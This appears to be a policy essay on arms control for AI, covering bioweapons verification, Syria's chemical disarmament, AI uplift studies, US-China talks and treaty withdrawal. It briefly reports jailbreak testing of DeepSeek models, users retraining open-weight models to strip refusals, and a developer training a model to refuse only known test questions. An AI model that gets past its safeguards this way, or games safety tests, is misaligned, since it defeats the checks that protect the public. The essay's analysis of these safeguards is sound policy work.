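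In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of rewriting would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide an illegal project in an undeclared laboratory or remove it before inspectors arrived. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of American drug companies and of the military's biodefence work. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

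The first objection was serious, since Biopreparat could probably have passed a few unintrusive visits. But inspections could have been useful even without proving a violation. A country that refused a visit, or whose vaccine factory made no vaccine, would have given the others a reason to look more closely. The draft would also have made cheating harder, because a government would have had to keep its cover story consistent across years of declarations.

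The objection about secrecy was more revealing. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had run secret projects to study the biological threat, including one that built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and another that assembled a small production plant from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, and they may have been right. But an inspector from a rival state would have struggled to tell defensive work from offensive work, just as American experts had in the Soviet Union.

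Other countries were also obstacles to the protocol. Several developing countries, along with China and Iran, wanted it to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, and Western governments refused. Others may have been content to let the United States take the blame. Still, the United States ended the talks, and it had the most advanced biotechnology industry and the most to hide from commercial rivals. It is in a similar position today with AI.

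### Inspectors in Syria

Unlike the biological ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Their hardest test began in August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed a way to avoid the bombing, and in September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons.

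Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the most dangerous ones away, Russian and Chinese warships helped to protect the convoys, and an American ship neutralised part of the cargo at sea. The operation continued after Russia annexed Crimea and Western governments imposed sanctions on Moscow, and the last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. Few other cases show rivals cooperating so closely on a ban during a crisis. But they agreed to it while the United States was threatening to attack Syria, and AI negotiators will not have a comparable threat to push the parties towards agreement.

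The inspectors could destroy only what they knew about. The United Nations records that they verified the destruction of all 27 chemical weapons production facilities in Syria. But in September 2024, 11 years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons still could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Samples had contained traces of chemicals that Syria never declared, and its explanations kept changing.

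Syria also continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the United Nations and the inspectors' organisation blamed the Syrian government. Russia had voted to create the team two years earlier, but it then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify the culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria opened up more fully to inspectors only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government took over. The inspectors then learned of many more sites they might need to visit.

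Chlorine was harder to deal with than sarin because it is also an ordinary industrial chemical used to purify water. Investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped it from helicopters, but the convention forbids using it as a weapon, not owning it. General-purpose AI models are more like chlorine than sarin. A government can't ban them for their chemistry capabilities without also depriving hospitals and students of them, so any rule has to deal with what people use them for.

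Even with these failures, the chemical ban has a better record than the biological one. Inspectors removed most of Syria's arsenal while the country was at war, and when Syria cheated, they gathered evidence that its allies found hard to dismiss. The convention also survived long delays by the United States and Russia, which missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles by 11 and 5 years respectively. Other members tolerated the delays partly because inspectors were there to watch the work. But inspectors can confirm that a declared stockpile is gone without knowing whether the declaration was complete. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

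### How much AI helps

None of these episodes involved modern AI, so the case for a new ban depends partly on how much AI changes what an attacker can do. The evidence on that is mixed.

The best experiment so far is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. It asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out harmless tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models of the time. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

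AI clearly did not turn most of these novices into competent virologists. But so few participants completed the whole sequence that the trial couldn't measure AI's effect on it with any precision. A rough calculation from those figures gives a range from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although that estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

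Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its more serious threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

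The trial and the report don't contradict each other, because the trial tested novices with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic described capable, well-funded groups using a model released a year later. The trial also measured hands-on laboratory work. A company can test whether a model answers expert questions correctly, but a correct answer doesn't mean the reader can do the work. No published trial has measured how much the 2026 models help novices in a real laboratory, so nobody knows how far the 2025 result still holds.

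Developers have mixed incentives too, because calling a model dangerous advertises its capability, while calling it safe avoids expensive restrictions. Independent laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take months, and the model is usually out of date by the time the results appear.

Past programmes give some reason to doubt that information is the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, and its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 hurt nobody. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that practical skill and good organisation matter more than written instructions, and that even the huge Soviet programme had trouble with both. AI could weaken this argument if it became good at noticing why an experiment had failed and suggesting what to change, as a colleague normally would for a beginner. For the same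 reason, a trial with older models may be a poor guide to newer ones.

### What an AI ban could require

Rival governments could agree on at least three rules, which would work separately or together. Each is harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

| Rule | Who could check it | What open weights change |
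| --- | --- | --- |
| No state uses AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | Hardly anyone, unless an insider talks or the work reaches a factory | A government can run its own copy, and no outside company sees its questions |
| Developers must put safeguards on models that could help outsiders | Regulators at home; rivals can test any model they can use | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies |
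| Governments report attempts to use AI for such weapons | The developer sees its own users; rivals can't tell secrecy from having nothing to report | No record of the attempt reaches the developer |

The rule on state use would add little for members of the two conventions, whose duties already cover weapons made with software. It might clarify those duties, and it would be new for the few states outside the conventions. But it would be harder to enforce than the conventions are. The Soviet programme needed buildings, equipment and thousands of employees, yet stayed largely hidden for years. A team using AI to design a toxin would need only computers until it began laboratory work, and many of its questions would look like ordinary drug research.

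The rule on safeguards has an advantage over most nuclear arms control promises because a rival can check part of it from abroad. Anyone who can use a public model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the center used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Beijing might dispute these figures, and an American agency has a reason to make Chinese products look bad. But Chinese testers could run similar tests on American models, and neither country would have to let inspectors into secret facilities.

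Such tests would cover only the versions of a model that the public can use. A company may keep a stronger version for its own staff, or remove the restrictions for a trusted customer such as an army. Testers would also need dangerous questions and correct answers, which they couldn't safely publish or share with a rival. The two governments could instead agree on milder questions that test whether the safeguards work at all, though a developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to refuse only those.

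The incentives are also better than in the launch example. Suppose safeguards cost each of two countries 6 units a year in lost sales and slower research. Suppose also that an attacker will use whichever country's model has no safeguards, so each country avoids an expected loss of 10 only if both have them. Each gains 4 if both comply, but a country that complies alone loses 6. A country whose partner complies would save 6 by cheating but lose 10, so it has no reason to cheat. Each country would comply if it thought the other was more than 60 percent likely to comply.

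But more than two countries have good AI. If a country depended on ten others, and each was 95 percent likely to comply, the chance that all ten would comply would be only about 60 percent, and the safeguards would barely be worth adopting. This example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all models as equally good. Guarding only the strongest models denies attackers the best help until weaker developers catch up, and that delay is useful if governments use it to prepare for an outbreak.

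Open weights are the most serious problem for this rule. A user with modest skill can retrain a published model until it stops refusing, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is a partial answer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject again, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and the method may not work as well on the largest models, which may be able to work out what was missing.

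A rule against publishing the most capable weights would be simpler, but it would restrict China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, partly to win users abroad who might otherwise choose American products. Beijing would see such a rule as another American attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also has reason to hesitate, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models.

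Reporting would require governments to give up the least. If a company noticed a user trying to get help with a nerve agent, it would tell its own government, which would warn any other country that seemed to be in danger. Rivals have shared similar warnings before. In December 2017 President Putin called President Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped Russia prevent a terrorist attack in St Petersburg. But a reporting rule can't ensure that the government receiving a warning believes it. In March 2024 Washington warned Moscow about a possible attack on large gatherings there. Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as an attempt to frighten Russians, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow.

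Nobody could verify that a government was reporting everything, and some reports would reveal how a company watches its users or how a spy agency gathers information. An honest government would still gain from taking part, because the next warning might protect its own citizens. The rule would work badly for open models, since a person running a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

That weakness is a good reason to monitor materials as well as models. An attacker who gets advice from a computer still needs supplies, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check their orders and customers. The American AI Action Plan would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that do this. Rival governments could promise to hold their own suppliers to a common standard without agreeing on anything about AI. The checks would work equally well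 whether an attacker used an open model, a closed model or a library.

### An AI system to check the biological ban

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The offer was striking because the United States had rejected inspections in 2001. Trump did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

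Software could help with some of the work. Members of the convention are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. These are written in many languages, and few governments have the staff to read them all. Software could compare the declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag a laboratory that had bought far more equipment than its published research would explain. But many members don't submit declarations, and a secret weapons programme would try to leave no trace in the other sources.

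Most of its alarms would probably be false, because there are so many legitimate laboratories. Suppose 5 of the world's 5,000 relevant sites hide weapons work. A system that flags 90 percent of those 5 and only 2 percent of the legitimate sites would flag about 104 in total, of which four or five would be hiding weapons work. That would be an improvement on 5,000 suspects, but someone would still have to visit the 104 sites, and the convention still gives nobody a routine right to do that.

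Designing a system that everyone trusted would also be hard. A country accused on the basis of American software would want to see the data and the program, and the United States might not want to show either. The members could instead run the system together, using only public data and published methods. Rivals could then repeat the analysis, though a country that was cheating could also study the program to learn how to avoid detection.

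Recent disputes suggest that governments are unlikely to accept a computer's assessment of a laboratory, since they can't agree on who should investigate an attack. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, which Washington denied, and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A year earlier Russia had proposed a review of the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, but the General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected the draft, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*.

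The obvious place to develop the American idea is a working group that the convention's members created in 2022. Its subjects include compliance, verification and how members should keep up with new science, which would cover AI. The group has until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, to produce recommendations. The convention's meetings in 2026 are not known to have produced any agreement on verification. China and Russia have long called for a legally binding protocol, so they might welcome American interest in verification, but they would probably ask why Washington is offering software after refusing inspectors.

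### Keeping models from non-state actors

Washington and Beijing have had the most direct discussion of AI help with such weapons. In May 2026, the month Trump visited Xi in Beijing, the two governments talked about keeping powerful AI models from non-state actors. This is a promising subject for rivals because neither has to admit wrongdoing or reveal anything about its own forces.

China and the United States have both described the danger in policy documents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The American AI Action Plan calls for testing the most advanced systems for similar risks. Officials could therefore begin by comparing what they test for, without committing either side to anything.

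The two governments would soon have to decide what keeping models from non-state actors means. It could mean protecting the weights of secret models from theft, requiring safeguards on models the public can use, or banning publication of the most capable weights. Protecting secret weights, which every leading company already wants to do, would be easy to agree on but would not cover models that are already public. A ban on publication would do the most to keep dangerous models from attackers but would be the hardest for both governments to accept. No written rule is known to have come from the May talks, but officials could continue the discussion in the dialogue on AI risks that the two sides announced in September.

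### A vote on new types of weapons

In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a Belarusian resolution against developing new types of weapons of mass destruction. According to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, 177 states voted in favour, and China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the 20 co-authors. The Belarusian announcement did not give the number of votes against or abstentions. When the committee adopted the same resolution in 2023, Reaching Critical Will recorded 174 votes in favour, 3 against and 1 abstention.

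This is weaker evidence of support for a red line than it appears from the numbers, although it comes from governments that the United States treats as adversaries. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry says that the country has put forward resolutions on this subject since 1996, so the idea is much older than today's AI models and most governments vote for it out of habit. The resolution is also not binding, and it relies on the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s.

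The Belarusian text also addresses a different problem, new types of mass-destruction weapons. In UN usage, these work on a new principle and are as destructive as existing kinds, so neither a virus designed with AI nor a new nerve agent would count. A state could therefore support the text without doing anything about chatbots that help terrorists make weapons banned since 1975. To cover this case, a sponsor could add a paragraph asking governments to prevent AI systems from helping non-state groups acquire any mass-destruction weapon. The 2023 text on terrorists, which passed without a vote, might be a better place for it because the United States would not have to support a Belarusian resolution.

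## Whether exclusion elsewhere spoils a narrow ban

Governments sometimes reject a proposal they agree with because of how the state proposing it has behaved in another dispute, such as trade, Taiwan or Ukraine. Diplomats call this linkage. It complicates AI bans because the government that most wants China's cooperation on AI risks is also trying to keep advanced chips from China.

People who think a narrow ban can work despite exclusion elsewhere argue that it helps the excluded state survive. A faulty launch system would kill that state's people no matter how badly its rivals treated its industry. In the two-state example, a government that valued automated launch at 6 and expected to lose 10 from accidents had good reason to keep people in charge, and a chip embargo would not necessarily change either number. Exclusion may even make agreement more useful to the excluded state. Belfield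 argues that an adversary with no hope of winning an AI race can accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalating coercion. A narrow ban would at least add to the agreements it could reach.

People who doubt that a narrow ban can work alongside exclusion elsewhere say that exclusion removes the contact and leverage the ban depends on. Officials who never meet can't settle a misunderstanding quickly, and a state under heavy sanctions has less to lose by cheating. Suppose a state would gain 5 by cheating and lose 50 if caught, half of it in trade and technology. A 10 percent chance of detection is about enough to deter it. If its rivals have already cut off trade and technology, the penalty falls to 25 and the chance of detection has to be about 20 percent.

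Exclusion could also make the banned act more attractive. China already fears that American AI will find its mobile missiles. If chip controls widened the American lead and raised the value of automated launch to China from 6 to 12, China would go from having no reason to break its promise to gaining 2 by breaking it. The effect may be small, since tracking missiles depends on satellites and secret data as well as chips.

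### A chip rule and a summit in one week

The chip rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 was a serious test because it threatened computing power that Chinese companies already relied on renting abroad. Singh cites a forecast that this rented power could make up a third of China's AI capacity by the end of 2027. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers chips for foreign customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres that already exceed the limit on computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most recipients of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, although Washington doesn't regard these countries as adversaries.

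Beijing responded the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also urged Washington to resolve differences through consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Both ministries complained that the rule went against understandings between the two sides. Two days later Trump and Xi reached another unwritten understanding, this one on military AI, and Beijing could reasonably doubt how reliable it was.

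Xi and Trump met on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks. Xi also called for closer communication to keep AI under human control, and said the two countries should manage the disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately. In this account, he raised Taiwan and AI without making one a condition of the other.

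The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding on major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. He had a reason to say so, since according to Katten, the Bureau of Industry and Security says his own department and the National Security Council were behind the chip rule. Trump also kept the two subjects apart that day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, without details, and said he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

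A government that excludes a rival from AI cooperation can easily call that exclusion a separate matter from a narrow ban. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That fairly describes a narrow ban alongside AI cooperation that excludes China. It is still uncertain whether Beijing will accept such an arrangement over the long term.

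The week showed that the two leaders could discuss military AI during a dispute over chips. It did not show that China would keep a promise that required it to give something up during such a dispute, because the understanding apparently required nothing new of either side. The dispute continued after the summit, and on 23 November China's Foreign Ministry stood by its objections, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The truce in the two countries' tariff war was due to expire in January 2027, so the understanding could face a harder test within weeks.

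### What earlier disputes interrupted

In several earlier disputes, the government that felt wronged stopped meetings, visits or practical work but left the underlying promise in place, at least at first.

| Dispute | What stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Talks between Chinese and American commanders, defence officials and naval officers, for over a year | The two countries' agreements on safety at sea and in the air |
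| American arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | US-China talks on arms control and non-proliferation | Work towards the Biden-Xi sentence on human control, agreed four months later |
| New American chip controls, December 2024 | Chinese exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The Biden-Xi sentence |
| American sanctions and NATO's expansion, October 2016 | Russia's part in a joint plan to dispose of weapons-grade plutonium | Russia's promise not to put that plutonium in weapons |
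| War in Ukraine, 2022–23 | New START inspections, meetings and data exchanges | The limits on warheads, by Russia's account, and notices of missile launches |
| Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Iran's cooperation with international inspectors | Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |

The events of 2024 are the closest parallel. China suspended nuclear talks with the Biden administration over Taiwan after only one round, held in November 2023. Xi agreed to the sentence on human control while the talks were still suspended. When Washington tightened its chip controls again about two weeks later, Beijing retaliated against American industry but did not withdraw its agreement, partly because the sentence required so little.

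A government can cancel a scheduled meeting to show anger and reschedule it later with little trouble. A promise about its own launch procedures involves no such event to cancel. To withdraw the promise, the government would have to announce that a machine might now launch its missiles, which would alarm its friends and its own public as well as its enemy.

Inspections are more vulnerable because they depend on visas and flights. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington replied that they could still travel. Whoever was right, exclusion in another field had given Russia a reason, or an excuse, to stop the visits. Sanctions also got in the way of talks in June 2023, when China refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart in Singapore.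 The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. American officials said the sanctions did not prevent a meeting, but Beijing thought it humiliating for him to negotiate under them.

A government can also break a promise without formally withdrawing from it. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later Russia annexed Crimea. Agreements that require states to give up something militarily useful can also collapse openly. In 2018 North and South Korea agreed to stop exercises and surveillance flights near their border. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea resumed its flights, and the North abandoned the whole agreement the next day.

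The record therefore suggests that a narrow ban can be kept separate from wider disputes mainly when it requires little of either side. The more a ban relies on visits and annual meetings, the more easily a dispute over Taiwan or chips can interrupt it. But without those contacts, neither side can check much or clarify the terms. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on definitions before they sign, rather than leaving them to later meetings.

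An incident channel needs less contact than inspections do. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, thinks the channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could still be useful when tension is high, though its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He also points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Both governments could start on that even if relations between them were poor.

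### China and Russia

China has retaliated against exclusion mostly through trade. This helps protect a separate ban, since Beijing has other ways to show anger. It also leaves China with a lot to lose if Washington catches it cheating on the ban. But Washington can no longer gain much leverage by threatening to withhold chips. Global Times reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips to China, and Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few of them anyway.

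China is more likely to object to a ban that a group of its rivals has already written. A rule on launch decisions should be easier for it to accept than the three-way arms cuts China has refused, because the rule would not freeze the size of anyone's arsenal. Washington could make acceptance easier still, without giving up any chips, by drafting the text with Beijing from the start.

Russia has less to gain from American chips and makes different demands. In January 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected an American offer of separate nuclear talks, saying that Moscow could not discuss arms control while the West was supporting Ukraine against it. Russia linked the two because it hoped to use nuclear talks to change American policy on the war. But it didn't link them consistently, since it kept sending notices of missile launches.

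America's allies, for their part, object to the prestige that Russia gains from a summit, even if it receives no technology. The Korea Times quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, who said Putin came away from Shenzhen with credibility and an "escape from pariah status". European leaders were in Berlin that day to show support for Ukraine, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, compared the summit to Yalta, where the great powers settled Europe's future in 1945. A British or French leader who signed an AI pledge beside Putin would face similar criticism, even if the pledge itself was sensible.

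### North Korea and the problem of status

If the United States invites North Korea to join a ban and promise that a human will always control its nuclear weapons, it may seem to accept that Kim Jong Un can keep them. North Korea's rivals have refused to accept that for 20 years. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council said the country could not have that status and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons.

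Kim Jong Un wants other countries to accept North Korea as a nuclear weapons state. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces describes the country as a responsible nuclear weapons state, and in September 2025 Kim said he would talk to the United States if it stopped insisting on disarmament. Signing a ban alongside the five recognised nuclear powers would help his case. It would also alarm South Korea and Japan, and more South Koreans might want their own nuclear weapons. Other governments might also conclude that a state can leave the NPT, build a bomb and wait for other countries to accept it.

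Still, leaving North Korea out is risky whatever its legal status, because a false alarm there could set off the automatic retaliation that its law requires.

Earlier treaties have worked around disputes over territory and recognition. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 neither recognises nor denies any country's claim to territory, so rival claimants could sign it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed governments to sign in Washington, London or Moscow. East Germany signed in Moscow, and the United States said this did not mean it recognised East Germany. An AI ban could copy both approaches. It could also apply to "every state" or "any state that possesses nuclear weapons", so that nobody would have to use the NPT's term for North Korea.

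This wording would solve the legal problem better than the political one, since Kim would still publicise his signature as a victory. A national declaration that nobody else signs would give him less to publicise, and China or Russia could ask him for it privately. States can also stay in contact without recognising each other. North Korea stopped answering the South's hotlines in April 2023 but kept open an armistice-era telephone line to the American-led UN Command at the border.

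It's not obvious why Kim would agree. He fears an attack on North Korea's leadership, which South Korea openly plans to strike if the North uses nuclear weapons. He would probably want protection for his command network in return for limits on automatic retaliation. Washington and Seoul would be reluctant to promise that, because destroying the network is one of their ways to stop an attack. The biological ban raises fewer of these difficulties, since North Korea already belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention.

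### Iran

Iran belongs in a ban on AI help with biological and chemical weapons. It is a member of both conventions, and it has a clear interest in such a ban because Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s killed and injured many thousands of Iranians. The United States accuses Iran of violating the chemical convention, which Iran denies. That dispute is a reason to include Iran in any exchange of warnings about terrorists, but to be careful about what the warnings reveal.

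Iran has no declared nuclear arsenal. If it promised human control over its own nuclear weapons, it would appear to announce that it had some or planned to build them. It could more easily support a general rule that no state may let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as it did when it voted for Resolution 80/23.

A ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would apply to Iran directly, since a country needs only drones or skilled hackers to carry out such an attack. But the ban would protect the networks of the United States and Israel, which attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and would give Iran no similar protection. In return, Tehran might ask for protection of its own nuclear sites, similar to the agreement between India and Pakistan.

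### Five routes to joining

The excluded states are so different that one invitation probably won't suit them all. Governments could choose among at least five routes.

| Route | Who joins | What binds them | How they leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel national declarations | Any state, one at a time | Reputation, unless a state intends its words to be legally binding | They issue a new statement or quietly change policy |
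| P5 statement | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Reputation | They stop repeating it |
| Bilateral agreement opened to others | The United States and China, then anyone who accepts their text | A treaty, or a political text if a treaty can't pass | They give notice |
| Protocol separate from the AI club | Members and outsiders on the same terms | A treaty with its own rules | They give notice; their place in the club doesn't matter |
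| Security Council resolution | Every member of the United Nations | International law, without signatures | They can't; the Council has to change it |

Parallel declarations are the easiest to start. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, although Washington later said Russia had not done everything it promised. Such declarations can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its officials' public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. The main weakness is that each government chooses its own words, and their AI pledges already differ in what they cover.

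A P5 statement would commit five of the nine nuclear-armed states to the same text. The five issued a joint statement in January 2022 affirming that a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and then made nuclear threats. The Shenzhen declaration repeated the line, but only three of the five joined it. China's foreign minister promised that the three would keep coordinating at working level. Adding Britain and France would be useful because they have accepted the broadest wording on AI. But any of the five can block a P5 text, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would not be part of it.

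A US-China agreement that others could join would need only two governments to start. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty this way, and more than 100 other states joined it. Latecomers would have to accept terms they had not written, which Russia would probably resent. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A political text, which would not need a Senate vote, is much more likely than a treaty.

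A separate protocol best fits a ban that sits beside a closed club. States can join a protocol without joining the main agreement if the text allows it. The United States, for example, has ratified two protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child but not the convention itself. An AI protocol would need its own meetings and budget, so that expelling a state from the club or denying it chips would not affect its duties under the ban.

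The opposite approach is to use chips as the reward for joining. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training. Members could keep and use AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders and could also stop outsiders from renting computing power. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first.

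Withholding chips from outsiders makes sense for a limit on training, because an outsider with enough chips could build what the members had given up. It works poorly for a ban on AI launch decisions, because a program that launches missiles needs so few chips that withholding them would not stop anyone from writing one. Russia and North Korea, which have the strongest motives to automate, already lack legal access to the best American chips. Tying the ban to chip sales would also mean that the next trade dispute could end both. The drawback of keeping them separate is that an excluded state gets no material reward for joining, so the ban has to be worth having for its own sake.

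A Security Council resolution is the only route that binds states without their consent. It would suit the rule against helping terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, because the Council could extend Resolution 1540 to cover AI. It would bind Israel, Iran and North Korea without raising the question of their status. But states don't always obey the Council. North Korea has ignored its orders to disarm since 2006, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea. A resolution on nuclear launch decisions would be weaker still, since the five permanent members could veto enforcement against themselves.

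### How a state could leave

Governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can see how to leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that listed conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly set out how a single member could withdraw.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
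| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
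| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months, or longer during a war | Nobody has left |

Finke's own proposal would limit the computing power that members use to train AI. The limit would last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation worked out when members could safely relax it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

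Little of this reasoning applies to a launch ban. A technician can change a program in minutes, so no realistic notice period would give the other members a technical head start. Notice would mainly give diplomats time to talk, which is a reason to require a year rather than four months. The ban would not need an end date either, because it directly targets the dangerous act of letting a machine order a nuclear launch. Finke sets an end date because computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and accepts that a rule aimed directly at a dangerous capability might not need conditions for relaxing it.

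Outsiders matter to both kinds of agreement. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because a state that never signed might catch up, and would omit the clause if no such state existed. In the two-state example, when suspicion drives both sides, automated launch was worth 16 to a state whose rival had already automated. With an expected accident loss of 10, a member facing an outsider that had automated would gain 6 by leaving. A launch ban could therefore collapse if Russia stayed out and its rivals believed that Perimetr worked without people. That is a good reason to find wording Russia can sign, even if it has to tolerate some version of Perimetr.

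Negotiators could borrow a withdrawal rule from the 2017 prohibition treaty. Under that rule, a member that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. This would keep a launch ban in force when it mattered most. Nuclear-armed governments would probably dislike the rule for the same reason. Russia, for example, was still fighting in Ukraine in late 2026, so it could not have left a treaty that contained it.

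Negotiators should also try to prevent arguments over whether a member has left. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day left to serve. Many governments still don't accept that it left. A ban could require a state that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

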